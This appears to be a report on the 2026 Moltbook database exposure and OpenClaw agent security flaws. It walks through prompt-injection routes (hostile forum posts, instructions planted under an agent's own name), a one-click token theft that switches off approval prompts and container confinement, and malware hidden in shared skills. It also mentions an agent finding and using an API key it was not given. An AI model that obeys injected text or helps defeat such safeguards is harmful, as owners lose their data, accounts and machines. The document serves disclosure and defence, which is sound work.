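# Exposed databases and leaked agent credentials at Moltbook and OpenClaw, 2026

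## Moltbook, OpenClaw and the credentials their agents held

In late January and early February 2026, security researchers found serious flaws in OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant on its owner's computer, and Moltbook, an online forum for such assistants that humans can watch. Anyone on the internet could access Moltbook's production database, and strangers could reach the control panels of thousands of OpenClaw installations.

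Both products involve AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages or running commands. To act for someone, an agent needs that person's credentials, which are secrets, such as passwords or tokens, that prove identity or grant access. Many credentials are API keys, secret strings that a program sends to a service to identify itself. Anyone who holds an API key can usually act as its owner.

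### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the software that became OpenClaw in November 2025. In his announcement on the OpenClaw blog, he describes it as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". By January most people knew it as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and on 27 January Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot after an early-morning brainstorm with users. He never quite liked that name, and on 30 January he settled on OpenClaw after a trademark search. Reports from those weeks use Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw for the same program.

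The owner installs OpenClaw on a laptop, a home server or a rented server, and talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook, divides the program into three parts. The gateway process connects the model, the chat apps and the tools, and holds the settings for all of them. Skills are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes code; users share thousands of them on a public registry, ClawHub (formerly ClawdHub). The heartbeat is a timer that starts a checklist of recurring tasks, by default every 30 minutes, so the agent also acts when nobody is talking to it.

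Owners configure the gateway from a web page called the control panel. A secret called the gateway token lets a browser or program control the gateway. By default, only the computer running the gateway can connect to it, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a survey by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. The model often runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenClaw uses the owner's API key to reach it.

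The agent is appealing because it has access to so much. It can answer email, run code, operate a web browser, check its owner in for a flight and control devices in the home. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison relays the example of an agent that received a voice message, converted the audio to another format, found an OpenAI API key and used it to have the recording transcribed. An agent can use any credential within its reach for its work, and anyone who manages to steer the agent can use those credentials too.

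### Prompt injection

An attacker can steer an agent without stealing anything by using prompt injection, which is placing text where the agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), an analysis for the identity-management company Okta, gives the example of an agent whose introductory post on Moltbook described its connections to its owner's calendar and home controls. A hostile post could contain an order to switch off the lights and turn up the heating, and the agent might obey.

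Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points out that OpenClaw has all three. It also reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks worries that, because OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory in files, an attacker could plant an instruction in harmless-looking pieces and let the agent assemble them days later.

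In his announcement of 30 January, Steinberger listed 34 security-related changes to the code, but he also called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry and urged users to choose strong models and study the project's security advice. Willison, who had not dared to install the program himself, wrote the same day that he thought the latest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but still a long way from guaranteed safety.

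### Moltbook and vibe coding

Moltbook brought large numbers of these agents together to read one another's posts. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, was a keen OpenClaw user who bought a new Mac mini for his agent and named it Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that he told *The New York Times* he wanted to give the agent a purpose beyond to-do lists and email. He chose to have it build a social network for other agents. Moltbook looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic forums. Censys dates the launch to 27 January, while other accounts give 28 January.

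Schlicht wrote on X that he had not written a single line of the code and that he had supplied the technical vision while AI did the rest. His account rests on his word, but vibe coding was already common by then. The term means building software by describing it to an AI system that writes the code, often without reviewing that code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report on the site by the cloud-security company Wiz, partly blames vibe coding for what went wrong, saying that AI tools did not yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who found several of the flaws in both products, gave an interview for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. He welcomed the newcomers and thought they would have to learn security as fast as they learned to vibe code, but he also said that experienced developers had always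 overlooked the same things. If he is right, AI authorship alone is a weak explanation for any particular flaw.

### How an agent joined

Registration began with a chat message. The owner sent the agent a link to a file of instructions on Moltbook's website, and the agent did most of the rest:

1. The agent downloaded the instructions and saved them as a skill.
2. It sent Moltbook a single registration request, which required no password or prior account.
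3. Moltbook created an account and issued an API key, which the agent would send with every later post or comment. It also generated a claim token and a verification code for the next step.
4. The agent passed a claim link to its owner, who posted on X to prove ownership. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a check by email as well.

The instructions also included adding Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat. At each visit, the agent would fetch a fresh file from the site and follow it. The interval between visits was at least four hours in the copy that Willison quoted on 30 January, and 30 minutes in a version that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote. They count six changes to the site's instructions over 40 days. Willison immediately saw the danger that whoever controlled moltbook.com, whether Schlicht or an intruder, could give new instructions to every agent that followed the routine.

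The registration procedure did not verify that a new member was an AI. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register accounts, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending the same kind of request as an agent. This makes the site's membership figures hard to interpret. Moltbook's home page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, and according to Platformer, the site claimed 1.5 million a few days later. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected posts from 27 January to 9 March, found about 121,000 accounts that had posted.

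### One owner's secrets

An imaginary user, Ana, runs OpenClaw on a small computer at home. She talks to her agent through Telegram, lets it read and answer her email, and has signed it up for Moltbook. Her setup depends on at least five secrets.

| Credential | Location | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | A file of model log-ins in OpenClaw's folder on Ana's computer | Use the model at Ana's expense |
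| Telegram bot token | OpenClaw's configuration file, a separate token file, or the computer's environment settings | Read messages meant for the agent and write to Ana in its name |
| Email token | Usually a configuration or credential file on Ana's computer | Read and send Ana's mail, as far as the token's permissions allow, and perhaps reset her passwords elsewhere |
| Gateway token | OpenClaw's main configuration file | Change the agent's settings and run commands on Ana's computer, given a way to reach the gateway |
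| Moltbook key | Moltbook's database, plus the copy that the agent uses | Post, comment and send messages as Ana's agent on Moltbook |

The locations of the model key and the Telegram token follow OpenClaw's documentation from February. Later versions moved the model log-ins into a small database for each agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated OpenClaw's credential storage a critical threat because it kept access tokens and API keys in unencrypted files. Anyone who could read Ana's files could read the keys too. The Alliance recommended using the operating system's protected key store instead.

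In *Secrets, storage, and logs*, a later page of the documentation, OpenClaw's developers ask owners to treat disk access as the trust boundary, restrict the folder to a single user, and encrypt the whole disk. Disk encryption protects Ana if a burglar steals the computer while it is switched off, but it does little against a malicious program running under her account, because the disk is already unlocked. The developers also warn that saved transcripts of the agent's sessions can contain secrets. If Ana ever pasted a password into the chat, a copy may still be there.

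The last two rows of the table differ most in their consequences, but readers of press reports from those weeks could easily confuse them. Fortune (2026) wrote that outsiders could access API keys for 1.5 million agents, and those were Moltbook keys. A thief with Ana's Moltbook key controls her agent's forum account and can publish a cryptocurrency scam under the agent's name. The key doesn't give access to her mailbox or computer, and it doesn't work with her model provider. The thief can also cause harm indirectly, because other agents read the hijacked account's posts and a post can carry a prompt injection, but that attack succeeds only if an agent follows the injected instructions.

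According to OpenClaw's security advisory, reproduced in GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, an attacker with a stolen gateway token has operator-level access and can change any setting and execute code on the machine that runs the gateway. On Ana's computer, this is remote code execution, meaning the attacker can run commands on her machine over a network. The attacker can then collect the model key, the Telegram token and the email token from their files. The one obstacle in the default setup is that outsiders cannot connect to the gateway directly. Some owners removed that obstacle, and the flaw described in the advisory let attackers bypass it through the owner's browser.

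Some owners tried to limit the damage by buying a Mac mini just for OpenClaw, but Willison noted that they still connected it to their private email. A dedicated computer protects the files on the owner's old one, though someone who steals the email token can still open the mailbox from anywhere.

### The researchers and the dates

O'Reilly is a penetration tester, hired to break into clients' systems, and the founder of the security firm Dvuln, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Wiz and the SANS Internet Storm Center spell his first name "Jameson". Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, investigated Moltbook's database, which O'Reilly had found independently. The security firm depthfirst discovered the flaw that leaked gateway tokens, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

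The main events fall within about two weeks:

- 25 January: O'Reilly searches the internet for exposed OpenClaw control panels. This is the date in AI CERTs; Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* has 23 January.
- 27 January: Clawdbot becomes Moltbot. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, warns of hundreds of exposed panels. Moltbook opens on this day or the next.
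- 29 January: OpenClaw's developers release version 2026.1.29, which contains the fix for the token flaw.
- 30 January: Moltbot becomes OpenClaw.
- 31 January: 404 Media reports on Moltbook's open database. Wiz contacts Schlicht's team at 21:48 UTC. Censys counts 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations.
- 1 February: Moltbook closes the last of the open tables at 01:00 UTC. The US vulnerability database run by NIST (2026) publishes its entry on the token flaw, CVE-2026-25253.
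- 2 February: Wiz publishes its findings on Moltbook, and OpenClaw's advisory on the token flaw appears.
- 3 February: The trade publication SecurityWeek reports the token flaw.
- 4 February: Kirk's analysis of both products appears.

Many owners were slow to install the new version. Most exposed installations were still running releases that carried one of the two older names, according to scan data from the research team STRIKE, as reported by HEAL Security.

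## Moltbook's open database

Moltbook stored its accounts, posts, votes and private messages with Supabase, a company that hosts databases and lets websites query them directly. The site's code included a key to the database, which is normal for Supabase. But Moltbook lacked the rules that should have limited what the key gave access to, so any visitor who found it could read and change the data in every table.

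### A public key with no rules behind it

On a traditional website, the browser sends requests to the company's own server, which controls what data it fetches from the database. Supabase lets code in the visitor's browser send requests directly to the database's web interface. The browser downloads this JavaScript code with the page, so anyone can open it and find the key.

According to Supabase's *API keys*, developers can safely put a publishable key in web pages, mobile apps and source code. The key identifies the application making a request, but not the person using it. Supabase also issues secret keys, which bypass the database's access rules, and Supabase's *Securing your data* warns developers never to expose them. Moltbook's JavaScript contained a publishable key, which is the right type for a web page.

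A publishable key is safe only if the database has row-level security (RLS), a set of rules for which rows each requester may read or change. Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, a database program. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a table has no such rules by default, so anyone with access to the table can reach all of its rows. If a developer turns RLS on but writes no rules, the database blocks all ordinary requests to read or change rows.

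Suppose a small forum keeps its three agents in one table:

| Agent | Owner | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Pip | Ana | key 1 |
| Rook | Ben | key 2 |
| Juno | Chloe | key 3 |

A stranger copies the publishable key from the forum's web page and asks the database for the name and secret key of every agent. Without row-level security (RLS), the database returns all three rows. The developer then turns on RLS and adds a rule that signed-in owners may read only the rows with their own name. Now the stranger's request, sent with the same publishable key, returns an empty list. If Ana signs in and sends the same request, she gets only Pip's row.

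Without RLS, the stranger could also change the table, for example by replacing Ben's key or deleting Juno. Supabase has an automated checker for database mistakes. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* classes a public table without RLS as an error because anyone with the project's web address can create, read, change and delete its rows.

O'Reilly thought that Moltbook had either never turned on RLS for its table of agents or failed to write any rules. The first explanation fits better, since PostgreSQL would have blocked the requests if RLS had been on with no rules. He also said that two SQL statements would have protected the keys. But a developer who turns on RLS must also write rules for everything the site does with the publishable key, or those features stop working. The omission is easy to miss because a site without RLS works normally for its visitors.

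### What the key opened

Nagli's team at Wiz found the key within minutes while browsing Moltbook as ordinary users. The researchers asked the database for a few agents' names and keys, a request that should have returned nothing, and received the keys of some of the site's most popular agents. When they requested tables that did not exist, the error messages included the names of real ones. They also obtained a description of the database's structure through GraphQL, a second query interface. They counted about 4.75 million exposed records.

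The table of agents held about 1.5 million Moltbook keys and the claim tokens and verification codes from registration. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 of the accounts (*It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*). An attacker could have used the tokens and codes to claim any of the other 1.47 million before their owners did.

Another table listed about 17,000 human owners, from which Wiz calculated an average of 88 agents per person. This ratio can't establish whether the agents were autonomous, because one person can own many agents that run unattended, but Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, took it to mean that the vast majority were not. The average is also not a typical number of agents per owner. Among accounts with a linked X handle, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of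 the handles controlled exactly one agent. Most of the 1.5 million agents were probably registrations that nobody had ever claimed.

Wiz's headline count of 35,000 email addresses is also hard to interpret. One table held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a developer product, and adding one address for each of the 17,000 owners would bring the total to more than 46,000. Wiz does not explain the difference. Its sample query skipped owners with no email address, so some owner records probably lacked one, and some people may have been in both tables.

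The database also held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. In some, agents had shared OpenAI API keys with one another in plain text. Unlike Moltbook keys, the OpenAI keys worked outside the site.

### Why write access was worse

An intruder with only read access to the database could steal an agent's key and publish new posts in its name. An intruder with write access could also rewrite existing popular posts without logging in. Wiz confirmed this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a short test notice.

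An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a well-read post and reached thousands of agents. They could also have defaced the whole site or altered votes and reputation scores. Wiz says the flaw raises questions about the integrity of all content from the period.

O'Reilly described to Gizmodo a variant that needed only a stolen key. Agents on Moltbook read their own past posts as well as other agents' posts. An attacker could post instructions under an agent's name and wait for the agent to read them as its own on its next visit. He imagined someone doing this to hundreds of thousands of agents at once. Neither he nor Wiz reported testing whether agents would follow instructions planted this way, so it is unknown how many an attacker could have controlled.

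### O'Reilly's discovery

O'Reilly found the open database independently of Wiz. He had already contacted Schlicht about a different flaw, which had let him trick xAI's chatbot Grok into signing up for a Moltbook account. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Schlicht replied that he was going to give everything to AI and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI to follow. He heard nothing back for a day, and during that time he found the database.

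To check O'Reilly's claim, a 404 Media reporter viewed the list of agents' keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to update his Moltbook account. O'Reilly pointed out that the list included the key for an agent belonging to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with 1.9 million followers on X. O'Reilly expected that if a thief posted something false as Karpathy's agent, a correction would never reach everyone who had seen it.

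### Three hours of repairs

Wiz first wrote to Schlicht's team through X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent the details of the flaw at 22:06. Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs.

| Time of repair (UTC) | What Moltbook closed | What it had missed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January, 23:29 | Tables of agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows | Write access, which still let anyone edit posts |
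| 1 February, 00:44 | Write access | Early-access email addresses, identity checks and developer applications |
| 1 February, 01:00 | The remaining tables | Nothing further that Wiz reported |

The exchange took three hours and twelve minutes, which is fast for a small team on a Saturday night. Moltbook's early fixes were incomplete because developers turn on RLS one table at a time, so fixing the tables in a researcher's report leaves the others unchanged. Wiz noticed the write access at 00:31, after two repairs, and the last group of tables at 00:50, after a third. A full list of tables without RLS at the start would have shown all of them. Once Moltbook had blocked writing, Wiz could no longer restore the post it had edited, and Moltbook's team deleted the post a few hours later.

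Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly reported any malicious use of the database before the repairs. The only changes they document are ones they made themselves while testing, to one post and one account. This is weak evidence that nobody else got in, because an intruder would have used the same public key as every visitor's browser, and neither report describes a search of the server's logs for suspicious requests. If the rules had been missing since launch, the database was open for about four days. 404 Media concluded that it was impossible to know how many of the posts from those days came from an AI.

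### The shutdown and the key reset

Closing the tables did not disable any keys that someone might already have copied, because a stolen key works until the service that issued it cancels it. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that Moltbook might hesitate to cancel every key because doing so would lock out every agent, and the site could not send out new keys unless it had recorded a way to contact each agent's owner. He assumed at the time that Moltbook had not replaced the keys.

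VKTR, a trade publication, reports that Moltbook went offline temporarily and forced a reset of all agent keys. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of posting patterns on the site, Li (2026) reports that the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and ended at about 13:25 UTC on 3 February. Li gives the start as 1 February in one place and about 17:35 UTC on 31 January in another. Only 1 February fits a 44-hour shutdown, and it also fits Wiz's timeline, in which the researchers were still editing a live post after midnight that day.

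On this reading, Moltbook stayed online for more than 16 hours after the last repair, and a key copied earlier would presumably have worked throughout. This order of events is hard to reconcile with VKTR's account that the site was offline during the patching. The reset did not protect people whose OpenAI keys had been in the private messages. They had to cancel those keys with OpenAI themselves.

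### Using the restart to find the humans

Li used the restart to study how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting alone. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person prompts at irregular times should post at uneven ones. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, which have the same average, give a value above 1.

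Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. The method left out 82% of accounts because they had posted too little. Li found that none of the site's viral themes, such as claims of consciousness and an invented lobster religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

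Li used the shutdown to test the measure. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first, as expected if the measure separated them from autonomous ones.

The reset seriously weakens this test because it cancelled every key, so even an agent that otherwise ran alone needed a human to set up its access again. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but the agent may still have written its own posts. Li also gives conflicting explanations. Li writes in one passage that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage, but in another attributes a high share of regular agents between 3 and 6 February to their needing no manual setup.

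The outage could also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent leaves 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours because the site is down. If the calculation includes the long gap, the agent scores about 1.45 and is classed as human-influenced, even though it otherwise posts at perfectly regular intervals. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to check its results against.

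In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) also found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, which they took as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But agents on laptops that their owners close at night would produce a similar pattern. Both studies make it likely that people shaped much of what happened on the site, but neither provides a reliable way to tell who wrote a particular post.

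### Secrets posted in public

Agents also leaked some credentials by putting them in public posts and comments, which anyone could read without direct access to the database. Row-level security (RLS) could not have prevented this, because a public forum's access rules have to let everyone read its posts, including any keys in them.

Three groups searched the public text for strings that looked like secrets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 matches for API-key patterns, from 101 agents, including at least one in Anthropic's format. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, looked for secrets to mask before releasing a dataset. They also found seven possible seed phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

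| Study | Text searched | Matches | Tests of the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January to 5 February | 572 API-key patterns | None reported |
| Brach and colleagues | 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments, 27 January to 7 February | 48 API-key patterns, 140 password-like strings, 7 seed phrases | None reported |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 27 January to 9 March | 13 keys or tokens for four named services, 13 generic API keys, 67 passwords | No working credentials confirmed |

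The largest collection of text produced far fewer API-key matches than the smallest, so the searches evidently defined a key differently and their counts aren't comparable. A match may also be a made-up example, a fragment or a cancelled key rather than a working one. The password search by Brach and colleagues matched whatever followed the word "password" and a separator, which could be ordinary text or a real password.

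Only Zerhoudi and colleagues report trying to find out which credentials worked. Where they could, they tested each key on the service it seemed to belong to. None of the keys for Amazon's cloud service, GitHub, Google Cloud or the payment company Stripe worked. For the generic keys and passwords, the surrounding text gave too little information to judge. Some keys were several days old when the researchers tested them, so a key that failed might have worked when the agent posted it.

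Deleting such a post offers limited protection because others may have copied it. Zhang and colleagues used a public archive of Moltbook that, according to Brach and colleagues, contains raw posts as they were captured. An owner whose agent has published a working key therefore has to cancel the key with the service that issued it.

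## OpenClaw's exposed control panels, stolen tokens and malicious skills

The credentials on an OpenClaw owner's computer could open mailboxes, chat accounts and the computer itself, whereas the agent keys in Moltbook's database worked only on Moltbook. In early 2026, outsiders had several ways to get the OpenClaw credentials. Some owners had put their control panels on the public internet. A flaw in the panel leaked the gateway token to anyone who could get an owner to open a web page. Criminals had also uploaded many add-ons containing malware to ClawHub, the skill registry.

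### How owners opened their control panels

The gateway is closed to other computers by default, and OpenClaw's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access, according to Censys. Many owners chose a quicker method. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security-ratings company Bitsight, describes people renting a cheap cloud server, installing OpenClaw on it and setting it to accept connections from any network. Online influencers recommended this setup while warning that the program had no guardrails.

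Owners who did this first saw an error message. The gateway checks the identity of each device that connects, and browsers block that check on an unencrypted page unless the page comes from the computer the browser is running on. Cruz found two common ways around the error.

Some owners installed a reverse proxy, a program that takes requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same machine. Suppose Ana, the imaginary owner from earlier, puts one in front of her gateway. When a stranger connects through the proxy, the connection reaches the gateway from Ana's own machine, which the gateway trusts, so it may let the stranger in without a password or token. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* (2026) classes this as a flaw in OpenClaw's handling of local connections and advises owners to check that their proxy passes on the request headers correctly, since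 these can show where a visitor really came from.

Other owners turned off the device check with a single setting, which the error message suggested to anyone who had to stay on an unencrypted connection. The gateway still required a password or token but had no minimum standard for either. Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a", which an attacker could guess almost immediately.

Older versions also had a mode with no authentication. The developers removed it in the first release under the OpenClaw name, but Cruz saw the number of exposed Moltbot installations keep rising afterward.

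SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), which covers research by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, puts more of the blame on the software. It reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network unless the owner restricted it. This conflicts with Censys's finding that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, and with Cruz's description of a setup step in which the owner chooses who can connect. Most owners of exposed panels had therefore probably chosen a setting that opened them, though the software made that choice easy.

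### What an open panel gave away

In late January, O'Reilly searched for exposed panels and found that a misconfigured panel let strangers read the agent's complete configuration file. According to Krebs on Security, the file included API keys, chat-bot tokens, signing keys and the secrets that link OpenClaw to other online accounts. OpenClaw stored these credentials as plain text.

The panel also gave access to months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat app. An intruder could message the owner's contacts as the owner. O'Reilly pointed out that an intruder could also deceive the owner by filtering out incoming messages or rewriting the agent's replies before the owner saw them.

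MITRE (2026), an American non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case under 25 January. According to its record, the researcher also typed requests into the panel's chat window and used the agent's skills to gain root access (full administrative control) inside a container. A container runs software in isolation, which can protect the rest of the machine but not the credentials stored inside the container.

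Real attackers were also looking for these panels. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel where the gateway accepts connections, and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. More skilled ones ignored the language model, connected directly to the gateway and tried to bypass its login or run commands. Their requests matched real functions in OpenClaw's code, so the researchers concluded that these attackers had read it. The decoy is good evidence of attempted break-ins, but not of how many succeeded against real owners.

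### How many installations were exposed

Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* warns that people used the word "exposed" for different situations. A scanner can recognise a control panel from its log-in page even if nobody can get past it. Far fewer panels let strangers in without a password or token. An installation running an old version with known flaws can also be vulnerable, whether or not it asks for a log-in.

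| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed installations | Access and known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | 25 January | Quick internet search, then some panels by hand | Hundreds | Eight of those he examined had no authentication |
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the panel's page title | 21,639 | Most asked for a token |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of the default port | More than 30,000 distinct installations over the period | No count of panels without authentication |
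| SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE | Published 9 February | Internet-wide scan | 28,663 internet addresses | 12,812 flagged as vulnerable to remote code execution |

These totals do not form a single growth curve because Censys and Cruz counted differently. Censys counted the panels visible on one day, and only those with Clawdbot or Moltbot in the title. The program had become OpenClaw the day before, so the search would have missed any panel with a new title. Cruz added up the installations that appeared over 13 days, including servers that people tried for an afternoon and then switched off, but missed those that used a different port. Exposure was nevertheless growing very fast, with Cruz's daily count rising by 177% between 27 and 28 January.

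SecurityScorecard's reported vulnerability figures differ. SiliconANGLE reports that 63% of the installations were exploitable, but 12,812 is 45% of 28,663. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, and a total of more than 40,000 from the first 24 hours of scanning. Some of the differences may come from when the figures were read, since the company updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, and others may come from different definitions of "exploitable".

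These percentages don't measure the share of installations that a stranger could have taken over at will. One of the best-known flaws, the token leak, worked only if the owner opened a hostile link or page. It also worked against installations that were not exposed, so internet scans can't measure how many people it endangered.

SiliconANGLE also reports that 549 exposed installations matched records of earlier breach activity, and treats this as a sign that attackers had already compromised some of them. This is weak evidence about OpenClaw, because many installations ran on rented cloud servers, and a server's address may have a bad history from a previous customer. SecurityScorecard's own account describes abuse as something to expect. Jeremy Turner, its head of threat research, predicted that somebody would try to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from the exposed machines.

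### The link that leaked the gateway token

The token leak, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces it to three steps in the control panel's code, each harmless by itself. The panel accepted a gateway address from a link and saved it, connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and sent the gateway token stored in the browser when it connected. An attacker could therefore write a link that named their own server as the gateway, and the panel of anyone who clicked it would send the token there.

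An attacker with a stolen token could log in to an exposed installation. The token alone would have been little use against Ana, whose gateway accepts connections only from her own computer, but a second flaw let the attacker reach the gateway through the browser on that computer.

Browsers normally restrict how a page from one website can interact with another site. This protection, called the same-origin policy, does not cover WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses, so a program that accepts WebSockets must check which site a request came from. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check, so a page from any website could connect to it through the owner's browser.

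Mav Levin, a researcher at depthfirst, combined the two flaws. Against Ana, the attack would run like this:

1. Ana opens the attacker's web page in a browser that she has already used to log in to her control panel.
2. The page opens the control panel in a background window and gives it the attacker's server as the gateway address. The panel sends the token to that server.
3. A script on the page connects to the real gateway on Ana's computer and logs in with the stolen token.
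4. The script switches off the prompts that ask Ana to approve dangerous commands. It also changes a setting so that commands run directly on her computer, even if she had confined them to a container.
5. The script runs whatever command the attacker has chosen.

The sequence takes milliseconds after the page loads, and Ana doesn't have to type or approve anything. The attacker can then read the credential files on her computer.

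The fourth step is possible because the gateway token lets its holder change the safeguards. Levin told The Hacker News (2026) that the approval prompts and the container are meant to contain a misbehaving language model, for example after a prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too. If a hostile email tricks Ana's agent, the agent still has to ask her before it runs a dangerous command, but someone with her token can remove that requirement first.

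### Who found the token flaw, and the repair

depthfirst's automated code-analysis system noticed the leak, and Levin found the missing origin check. A team at the security company Ethiack had reached the same result independently. According to Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, the team pointed its AI testing tool, Hackian, at a live OpenClaw installation without giving it any inside information. The tool took about an hour and 40 minutes to find and confirm the flaw. Branquinho credits it with finding the token leak autonomously, while the extension to local installations seems to have been joint work with the human researchers.

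Ethiack reported the flaw on the evening of 26 January, and the fix was in OpenClaw's main code a little over two days later. Owners received it in version 2026.1.29, which The Hacker News says was released on 30 January. The control panel now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. The token no longer leaks silently, but an owner who confirms a hostile address without reading it would still give the token away. OpenClaw's security advisory mentions only this prompt, not a new origin check.

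depthfirst also told owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens. Owners had little time to prepare. Branquinho's article, dated 29 January, links to the complete attack code, and depthfirst published its own details on 1 February, when many owners were still running older versions.

Researchers have demonstrated the attack, but the published evidence does not show criminals using it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment from 3 February by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. CISA listed exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that attack code was public but the agency had no evidence of real attacks. The assessment came only two days after depthfirst's article, so it does not rule out later attacks.

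### O'Reilly's test skill

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the gateway, because the owner installs the skill willingly and the agent follows its instructions. ClawHub did little to vet authors. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) reports that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there.

O'Reilly tested the registry in late January with a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media, it only showed users a message that they had been harmlessly hacked. Visitors to the registry judged a skill partly by its download count, so O'Reilly wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to his.

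The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, according to MITRE's record of the experiment. This figure reflects how easily an attacker could fake popularity rather than how many people installed the skill. The experiment also showed that a hidden instruction in a skill could run code on a user's computer, and a criminal could have used the same access to steal credentials.

O'Reilly then uploaded an image file containing JavaScript to ClawHub. Visitors who opened it heard a song from *The Matrix* while lobsters danced around a picture of him as the film's hero. 404 Media writes that the code ran on ClawHub's servers, but O'Reilly called the flaw stored cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's code and the visitor's browser runs it. Such code can act as whoever is logged in. If that person has published a popular skill, an attacker might be able to alter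 the skill and reach people who already trust its author.

O'Reilly said that Steinberger responded at once, without defensiveness, and began to publish fixes. O'Reilly also wrote some of the fixes himself.

### Criminal skills on ClawHub

Criminals were already using the ClawHub registry to distribute malicious skills. On 1 February the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with his OpenClaw agent, which narrates the report, and checked every finding himself.

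The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as useful tools, including 111 as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 29 with names that imitated ClawHub's own software. Each had professional-looking instructions that listed a program to install first under prerequisites, and that program was the malware.

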